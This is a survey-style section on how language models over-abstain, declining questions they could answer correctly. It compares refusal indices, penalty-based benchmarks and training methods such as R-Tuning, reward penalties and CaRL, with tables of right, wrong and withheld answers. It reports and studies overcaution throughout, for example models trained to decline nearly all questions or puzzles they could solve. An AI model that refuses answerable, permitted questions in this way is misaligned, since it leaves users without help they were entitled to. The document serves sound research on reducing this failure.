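| Model | Answered: right, wrong | Withheld: would be right, would be wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 10 | 10, 40 | 0.80 |
| B | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0.30 |
| C | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 0 |
| D | 49, 31 | 1, 19 | 0.79 |

The first three models abstain on half of the questions. For each of them, the share of questions that the model abstains on and would have answered wrongly is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For model A this share is 0.40, which gives ρ ≈ 0.81 and an index of 0.80.

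A, B and C abstain at the same rate, but C's choice of which questions to skip is no better than random. D abstains much less often than A but has almost the same index because it predicts its own errors about as well. The index therefore doesn't show whether A or D is preferable. A scores higher when L is above 9/21, or about 0.43, and D scores higher when L is below that.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index (0.52), and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest (0.12). More accurate models scored only slightly higher, and larger models showed no clear advantage. The developer mattered more, which suggests that training methods strongly affect this ability.

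They also gave models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. In five models, the abstention rate varied across the prompts by 39% of its average, while the index varied by only 9%. Asking for more or less caution mostly changed how many questions the models declined, not how well they chose which ones to decline. A prompt that reduces over-abstention is therefore likely to add hallucinations.

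In a second comparison, five models had an average index of 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, which their training data probably covered. The average was lower in the situations where abstaining matters most, falling to 0.24 when a supplied text contained conflicting answers and to 0.32 when it contained no answer.

The index needs more questions than accuracy does to give a stable figure. Gemma-3-12B's estimate of 0.25 lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one published result must contain a mistake. Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not suit tasks other than factual recall. On a long proof, one forced attempt would be weak evidence of whether the model could have found the answer with more time.

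### Tests that subtract for errors

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. The best documented is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L = 1 and scores run from −100 to 100. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero.

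The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but that can't be right, because the same article gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. The figures fit if the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. By that definition, Gemini 3 Pro would have given wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

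The shares of wrong and withheld answers below are calculated from accuracy and either the index or the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis and the article reported these figures at different times. The calculated shares may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 |
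| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because it declined to answer more often. The share of questions it declined was about 17 percentage points higher, and the share it got wrong was about 18 points lower, while its accuracy barely changed. Artificial Analysis later put the two models' accuracy at 55% and 56%. The additional questions the newer model declined therefore seem to be almost entirely ones that the older model got wrong.

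Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 4 percentage points more of the questions than Claude Fable 5 and got roughly half of the additional ones right. Artificial Analysis gave it a higher accuracy but the same index of 43. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, it would have scored about −5, compared with about −1 for its predecessor. Rounding could account for part of this small difference.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points higher on the index. A ranking by accuracy alone would not have shown GPT-5.5's additional wrong answers, which were worth 15 points.

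On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they abstained on about 96% of the questions they did not answer correctly. The rate doesn't show how many of those questions they could have got right. On an earlier version, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer and perhaps some it could. Finding out whether a model withheld correct answers would take a second run without the option to abstain, as in Pan and colleagues' method.

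Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI took the three SimpleQA shares from GPT-5's 2025 system card. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. They consider it a better measure than accuracy.

A net score is most informative when reported with the percentages of correct and wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scored 20 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and 37% incorrectly, but a model that answered 20% correctly and abstained on the rest would get the same score.

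Tests may also count safety refusals as failures, which further complicates these reports. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Its score fell to 56% when testers counted the refusals as failures, and neither figure measures over-abstention.

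### Objections to penalties

Kalai and colleagues argue that a penalty for wrong answers is fair if the question states it, even if its size is arbitrary because nobody knows how much harm a particular error will do. Several national exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt and do well at any penalty size, whereas a hidden penalty favors models that guess more at some sizes and models that abstain more at others.

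Stating the penalty for wrong answers makes the test fair but not realistic, because users rarely state a confidence threshold, as the researchers acknowledge. A model could therefore follow stated penalties well and still misjudge how careful to be in ordinary use. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated penalties, chosen to fit the context, could measure that judgement separately.

A second worry is that models will ignore the stated target. The four leading models in the Nature study did respond. With one exception, they abstained more each time the target rose, and stating a penalty of 1 improved their scores by 3 to 20 points. But they did not respond enough to avoid the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 described earlier. Kalai and colleagues would count this as a useful result, since a test with several stated penalties reveals this kind of overconfidence.

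For over-abstention, the most important objection to penalizing wrong answers is that it can reward blanket caution. In Pan and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly and about 60% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained on 93% and answered about 2% correctly and 5% wrongly. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 scores about −26, Haiku scores about −3 despite giving almost no useful answers, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

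A model that abstains on every question cannot score above zero on AA-Omniscience. Scoring higher requires correct answers, and the current leaders score far above zero. Most models in the original study did not succeed by abstaining either. *AA-Omniscience* reports that one model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%.

Scoring the same responses under several penalties also shows when a model is too cautious. With no penalty (L = 0), Haiku scores 2 and GPT-4.1 scores 34. Haiku scores higher only when L exceeds about 0.6, so which model is better depends on whether errors in the intended use are harmful enough to justify a penalty that high. An error does very little harm when a program can reject wrong answers automatically, as Lean does with faulty proofs. A theorem-proving test that subtracted a full point for each rejected proof would encourage models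 to give up on problems they might have solved.

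## Training models to say "I don't know" without overdoing it

Developers can train a model to abstain by showing it examples of when to say "I don't know" or by rewarding it for abstaining instead of guessing wrongly. Both methods can reduce wrong answers, but they also tend to reduce correct ones, because a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer often starts declining some that it can.

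### Labels for what a model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on questions paired with the responses it should give. Usually each question comes with its correct answer, even if the model never learned the fact. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argued that this teaches a model to guess. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) found some support for that. After fine-tuning on correct answers alone, Meta's open model LLaMA2-Chat-13B correctly answered 87.7% of 1,000 questions it had previously got right.

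For R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each training question once. In the training text, they then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right, and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They fine-tuned the model on the result. Because the label depends on a single attempt, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labeled "unsure".

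The researchers measured how well the tuned models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Six of these gains were under one point, but three, all with the largest model, were between 10 and 17 points. The tuned models also declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. Those sets had no matching answerable questions, so the results don't show how selective the models were.

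Yang and colleagues reduced the noise in the labels by sampling ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. In their simplest method, a question was labeled "I don't know" only if all ten answers were wrong. This rule is lenient because answering with a 10% chance of being right is worthwhile only if the penalty L for an error is below 1/9. Another method used all ten answers as separate training examples and replaced each wrong one with "I don't know". A question that the model got right nine times appeared nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know".

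They also defined an over-conservativeness score that compares the model before and after training. Of the questions that it originally got right, let A be the number it still gets right, B the number it now gets wrong and D the number it now declines. Then

over-conservativeness = D / (A + B + D).

Wen and colleagues' survey uses the same name for the share of all answerable questions that a model declines to answer. Yang and colleagues' version is better evidence of over-abstention because it counts only questions that the model had answered correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A second measure, the prudence score, is the share of abstentions among questions that the model did not get right either before or after training.

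The table gives both scores for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and on Non-AmbigQA, which did not.

| Method | TriviaQA: over-conservativeness | TriviaQA: prudence | Non-AmbigQA: over-conservativeness | Non-AmbigQA: prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain, no training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 5.0% | 19.8% |
| "I don't know" if all ten answers were wrong | 9.9% | 47.7% | 9.8% | 31.0% |
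| The same, with confidence stated in words | 10.7% | 58.9% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| "I don't know" for each wrong answer | 15.9% | 67.7% | 24.4% | 64.7% |

On TriviaQA, the two middle methods were better than permission alone on both measures. On Non-AmbigQA, every increase in prudence came with more needless abstention. The last method made the model decline almost a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

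### Why the caution spreads

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which labelling questions by correctness lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. The paper gives two explanations for the needless abstentions.

One reason models learn to abstain too often is that questions they represent similarly can get opposite labels in training. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the representations of questions labelled "I don't know" overlapped heavily with those of questions that kept their answers. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it learns to abstain on some of both.

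The other is that fine-tuning changes what the model can do, while the labels are based on what it could do beforehand. By the end, some training examples train it to decline questions it could now answer.

Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy even when it doesn't teach the model to abstain. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered 66.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training and 45.4% after training with "I don't know" labels. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers alone, accuracy still fell to 55.0%, so more than half of the drop to 45.4% may come from fine-tuning itself.

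*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) labels mathematics problems in a similar way, changing the target response to "NA" if none of a small model's sampled solutions is correct. This is riskier for hard problems that the model solves only occasionally. With eight samples, for example, a problem that it solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being labelled "NA". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) still lists both over-abstention and hallucination as possible results of abstention fine-tuning.

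### More caution or better choices

Suppose a model has some internal confidence in each answer and abstains when that confidence falls below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes both wrong and right answers, and plotting how many of each remain at every cutoff gives a curve. Training that only raises the cutoff moves the model along this curve, whereas training that makes confidence a better guide to correctness improves the curve, so the model can give more right answers for the same number of wrong ones.

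If training removes wrong answers without losing right ones, the new model scores higher whatever the penalty L for a wrong answer. If it removes w wrong answers but loses r right ones, the new model scores higher only when L is above r/w. In that case the model may only have become more cautious. Comparing the old and new versions at the same coverage shows whether it has also improved in other ways.

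Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce needless abstention by discarding training questions on which the model was improving and choosing the rest partly by how consistent its answers were. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this reduced wrong answers from 21.6% with the original labelling to 9.6%, but it also reduced right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. The model gave fewer right answers than with the original labels in seven of eight comparisons.

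It looked like a clear success because of how the researchers scored it. If C and W are the shares of right and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are those shares before training, their score equals

C − W × (C₀/W₀).

This is the usual penalised score with the penalty L set to C₀/W₀, here about 2. The remedy scores higher at that penalty, but the original labelling scores higher when L is below 10.6/12.0, or about 0.88. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 75% to 85%, so the extra abstentions were far from random. A stricter cutoff on the original version might have achieved the same.

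### A penalty in the reward

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by letting the model try each problem and rewarding the result. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. The training penalty λ sets the confidence threshold just as L does.

They first tested whether stating the penalty was enough. Eleven leading models took tests of arithmetic, medicine and science with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' study, by contrast, responded to stated penalties, but on short factual questions.

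Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out which is which from their statements. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained a separate model for each value of λ. Some of the figures below are derived from other published results.

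| Training penalty λ | Puzzles: right | Puzzles: wrong | Puzzles: withheld | MATH: right | MATH: wrong | MATH: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | about 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 77.5% | at most 3% | 19.5% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 66% | about 0.5% | about 33% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

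Accuracy on the problems the models answered rose from 84% to over 99% on the puzzles, and from 88.6% to 95.8% on MATH. With λ = 1, the model abstained more often on harder puzzles, on about 60% of them compared with about 10% of the easier ones.

On MATH, raising λ from 0 to 1 eliminated about 0.2 right answers for each wrong one, while raising it from 1 to 10 eliminated about 7. This is as expected when a model moves along a trade-off curve, because it first abstains where its answers are least likely to be right and then has to abstain on better ones.

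The model trained with λ = 10 answered only 65.6% of the MATH problems, while the version trained with λ = 0 got 88.6% right. So the λ = 0 model solved at least two thirds of the problems on which the λ = 10 model abstained (23 of 34.4 percentage points). Abstaining on them can still be sensible if a wrong answer really is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, because the model should then answer only when it is at least 91% confident.

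A single model that adjusts to the penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each one. The researchers tried to train one by stating a different penalty, λ, in each prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

### Passing on the declined questions

When one model abstains, another can try the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and, whenever a model abstained, passed the problem to the next most cautious. With the models from λ = 10 down to λ = 1, this chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered. The least cautious model alone got almost exactly as many right but 11.4% wrong, so the chain improved on it rather than just adding caution. The chain took an average of only 1.53 attempts per problem.

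Adding the model that abstains least to the end of the chain produced another 1.4 points of right answers but also 3.1 points of wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.46. Abstaining was mostly the right choice on the problems that the other four models had all left unanswered.

Asking the same model again also worked. The λ = 1 model declined to answer 19.5% of the logic puzzles on its first attempt. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times and accepted the first answer, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell to 0.5%. The model could therefore solve about four in five of the puzzles it had first declined. This is a high rate of over-abstention, but more computing time can largely undo it.

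### When abstention never appears, or takes over

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p) > r, and so p > (1 + r)/2.

They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know".

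| Reward r for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / withheld | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained when r was −0.5, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At r = 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training it got 47% right, so answering everything would earn it an average of −0.06, while abstaining on everything earns 0.3. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, slightly more than abstaining, which may explain why it kept answering.

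The training didn't always help. When Jha and colleagues offered the untrained Qwen model an "I don't know" option, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training with r = 0 left the wrong answers at 27% and reduced the right ones to 56%. The test had only about 100 questions, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

On MATH, which has no answer options, Granite by contrast almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Training with r = −0.25 raised its accuracy to 66%, but it still never abstained.

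The researchers tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on R-Tuning-style labels. After further training with r = −0.5, Granite got 21% right and 34% wrong and declined 44%. Its share of right answers was about 45 percentage points lower than that of the version that never abstained, and its share of wrong answers was no lower. Part of the loss came from the model getting worse at mathematics, since it got only 25% right even when a harsher penalty for abstaining cut abstentions to 5%.

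The training algorithm helps explain both extremes. It scores each response against the model's other responses to the same question. If the model abstains every time, all the responses earn the same reward and it learns nothing. Terven and colleagues point out that if the model answers every time, changing the penalty in their reward has no effect, because the penalty lowers every score by the same amount. The model needs a mixture of answers and abstentions to learn when to abstain.

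### The Countdown game

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Adding numbers increases the combinations to search, so the difficulty is easy to control. The researchers tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, with three to eight numbers.

The models almost never declined a puzzle without encouragement, however often they failed. Even with explicit instructions to admit defeat, they still made over 80% of their futile attempts on the hardest puzzles. (The paper says that untrained models never decline, but its later results give rates of 14% and 8% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.)

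Guan and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns:

- Specious reasoning looks sound but breaks a rule or contains an arithmetic error. In one solution, the model used the number 6 twice and then claimed to have used each number once. This pattern made up 57% to 68% of failures.
- Endless generation keeps trying new combinations until the response reaches its length limit. It made up 30% to 40%.
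- Degenerate repetition goes over the same steps again and again. Its share fell from 13% on easy puzzles to 2% on hard ones.

Endless generation ends without a conclusion, like the "cognitive fixation" that Liu and colleagues found on unanswerable problems.

To compare needless abstention with overconfidence, the researchers sampled several answers from Qwen3-32B and called a puzzle solvable if more than half were correct. When they encouraged the model to admit failure, it attempted an "unsolvable" puzzle in 20% of cases and declined a solvable one in 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, though, it declined about 10% of those it could usually solve. The cutoff also hides some over-abstention, since declining a puzzle counts as ideal even if the model solves it 40% of the time. Attempting such a puzzle does little harm in this game, because anyone can check the answer with a calculator.

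The training method CaRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. To make sure there are refusals to learn from, it takes each failed attempt, keeps the reasoning, replaces the final answer with "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem" and a summary of the attempt, and adds this version to the training data with a reward of 0.

This shouldn't teach the model to decline everything it sometimes fails at. If it solves a puzzle with probability p, then for every 100 attempts there are 100p rewards of +1, 100(1 − p) of −1, and 100(1 − p) added refusals with a reward of 0. The average reward is

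(2p − 1) / (2 − p).

Training favours refusing only on puzzles that the model fails more than half the time, because those are the only ones where a refusal earns more reward than answering does on average.

Guan and colleagues trained on Countdown alone, then tested on both Countdown and Sudoku. The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy and refusal rates.

| Test and model | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after | Withheld: before → after |
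|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-8B | 59.7% → 61.0% | 26.4% → 1.8% | 13.9% → 37.2% |
| Countdown, Qwen3-14B | 63.3% → 67.3% | 28.9% → 0.3% | 7.9% → 32.5% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-8B | 46.9% → 46.3% | 42.5% → 17.1% | 10.6% → 36.6% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-14B | 50.8% → 44.9% | 30.6% → 16.3% | 18.6% → 38.9% |

On Countdown, both models gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so their scores improved whatever the penalty for wrong answers. On Sudoku, Qwen3-8B lost very few right answers, but Qwen3-14B lost about 0.4 right answers for each wrong one it avoided. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems and the GPQA science questions fell by less than 2 points, while Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on GPQA fell from about 40% to 23%.

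Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals did much worse. It worked reasonably well on Countdown, but on Sudoku the tuned Qwen3-8B declined 95% of the puzzles and solved none, down from 47% solved before tuning.

The researchers didn't ask again about the puzzles that CaRL's models declined, so the amount of over-abstention is unknown. One of their success stories is a puzzle with the numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44 and the target 151. The trained model gives up, reporting that no valid expression had reached the target, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model can assess solvability. But the puzzle has a solution, which the paper also prints:

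(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 155 − 4 = 151.

The trained model recognised that it had failed to solve the puzzle, but it had not established that the puzzle was impossible. Giving up was still better than the untrained model's series of false solutions, and the trained model may not have been able to find a correct one.

### People stop sooner

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared how long people and reasoning models work before they succeed or fail. Problems that took people longer generally took models longer too, but people and models differed across attempts at the same problem. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. On a set of intuitive reasoning questions, the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than their successful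 ones.

The pattern didn't hold on a third set, about relations between things. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer in both, though each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model also made only one attempt per problem, so the comparison is between models that solved a problem and models that didn't. A weaker model might fail more and also write more.

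A solver that keeps searching until it finds an answer will spend longest on its failures. People can also quit, and some did so early on the visual puzzles. The quickest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Some of these people might have solved the puzzle if they had continued, so they didn't necessarily quit at the right time.

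On Countdown, Qwen3-32B's overconfident attempts used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals, and CaRL shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 16% on AIME and 25% on GPQA. This kind of training makes models more like people who quit early, which saves effort on hopeless problems but is a drawback on research problems that require long persistence.

### Choosing among finished answers

Terven and colleagues trained a filter without changing the model's candidate answers, so their results are a clean test of whether training improved the trade-off between coverage and errors. On TriviaQA, with a confidence threshold of 65%, the original filter released 40.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The trained filter released about 41%, of which 16.2% were wrong. It released fewer wrong answers at nearly the same coverage, so it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

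They also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain, which mostly made it more cautious. Before this training, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the questions when given the threshold, and got 42.9% of its answers wrong. The four trained versions answered 27.5% to 46.3% of the questions and got 22.1% to 31.0% of their answers wrong. The best-scoring version answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong. It answered fewer questions than the trained filter did over the same two thresholds, and got a larger share of them wrong.

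The researchers also tried larger comparison groups, more varied thresholds and a reward that depended on the stated threshold. None reliably improved the results, and the direction of the effect changed between repeated runs. Penalising errors did help in an earlier experiment, where rewards with a penalty clearly outperformed right-or-wrong rewards.

This doesn't show that filters are always better. The filter used 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used 504, although the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24 hours and the three filter runs took less than two. A filter also can't reduce over-abstention when the model hasn't produced an answer, because it can't recover a proof that the model never attempted.

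### When the model gets better

A model trained to say "I don't know" to questions that are too hard for it can keep doing so after it becomes able to answer them. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the others. On MMLU, its chance of choosing the right answer rose on up to 69% of the questions where that chance had been below one half. "I don't know" labels on those questions would have started to become outdated during training. On TriviaQA, the share was 12% to 23%. Any rise counted, however small, so the model may still have been unable to answer many of the questions.

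Peng and colleagues tried to keep the target current. Their training measures β, the share of correct answers among the model's latest attempts at a problem, and rewards an admission that the problem is beyond its ability by

k × (τ − β),

where τ is a target accuracy and k sets the size of the reward. If τ is 0.5 and the model solves two of eight attempts, declining earns 0.25k. If it later solves six of eight, declining costs 0.25k. A fixed target has the drawback that a model which improves on most problems is eventually penalised for nearly every abstention, so Peng and colleagues raise τ during training. With a fixed target, the final model declined 4.4% of questions, compared with 6.9% with the rising one.

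In this scheme a wrong answer earns 0, so answering earns β on average. Declining gives a higher reward only when k(τ − β) > β, or β < kτ/(1 + k). With k = 1, the actual threshold is τ/2, half the stated target. The model therefore answers more often than τ suggests, which may help explain why Peng and colleagues' method compared well with TruthRL, an earlier method that also rewards right answers, abstentions and errors differently. Qwen3-1.7B got 39.0% right and declined 18.6% after TruthRL, compared with 45.5% and 10.6% after their method.

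They also subtract half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. With Qwen3-4B, this penalty raised accuracy on solvable problems from 60.6% to 62.6% but lowered recognition of unsolvable ones from 84.8% to 81.5%, so the model mostly became less cautious. Compared with the original model, the full method raised accuracy on solvable problems from 43.4% to 69.4% and recognition of unsolvable ones from 38.8% to 87.5%. Much of the gain on solvable problems probably came from practice at the same kinds of puzzle, since training on solvable problems alone also raised accuracy.

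Updating β does not entirely solve the problem of outdated abstentions, because the formula counts an abstention as an incorrect attempt. If the model declines a problem every time, β is zero and the reward for declining is at its highest, even if the model can now solve it. β can't reflect the improvement until the model attempts the problem.

A model that abstains too often can recover while it still attempts some questions, as Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model did. Early in training it declined 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only about 10%. The λ = 20 model never recovered. After improving a model, a developer could have it attempt a sample of the questions it declines, and retrain it if it now solves many of them.
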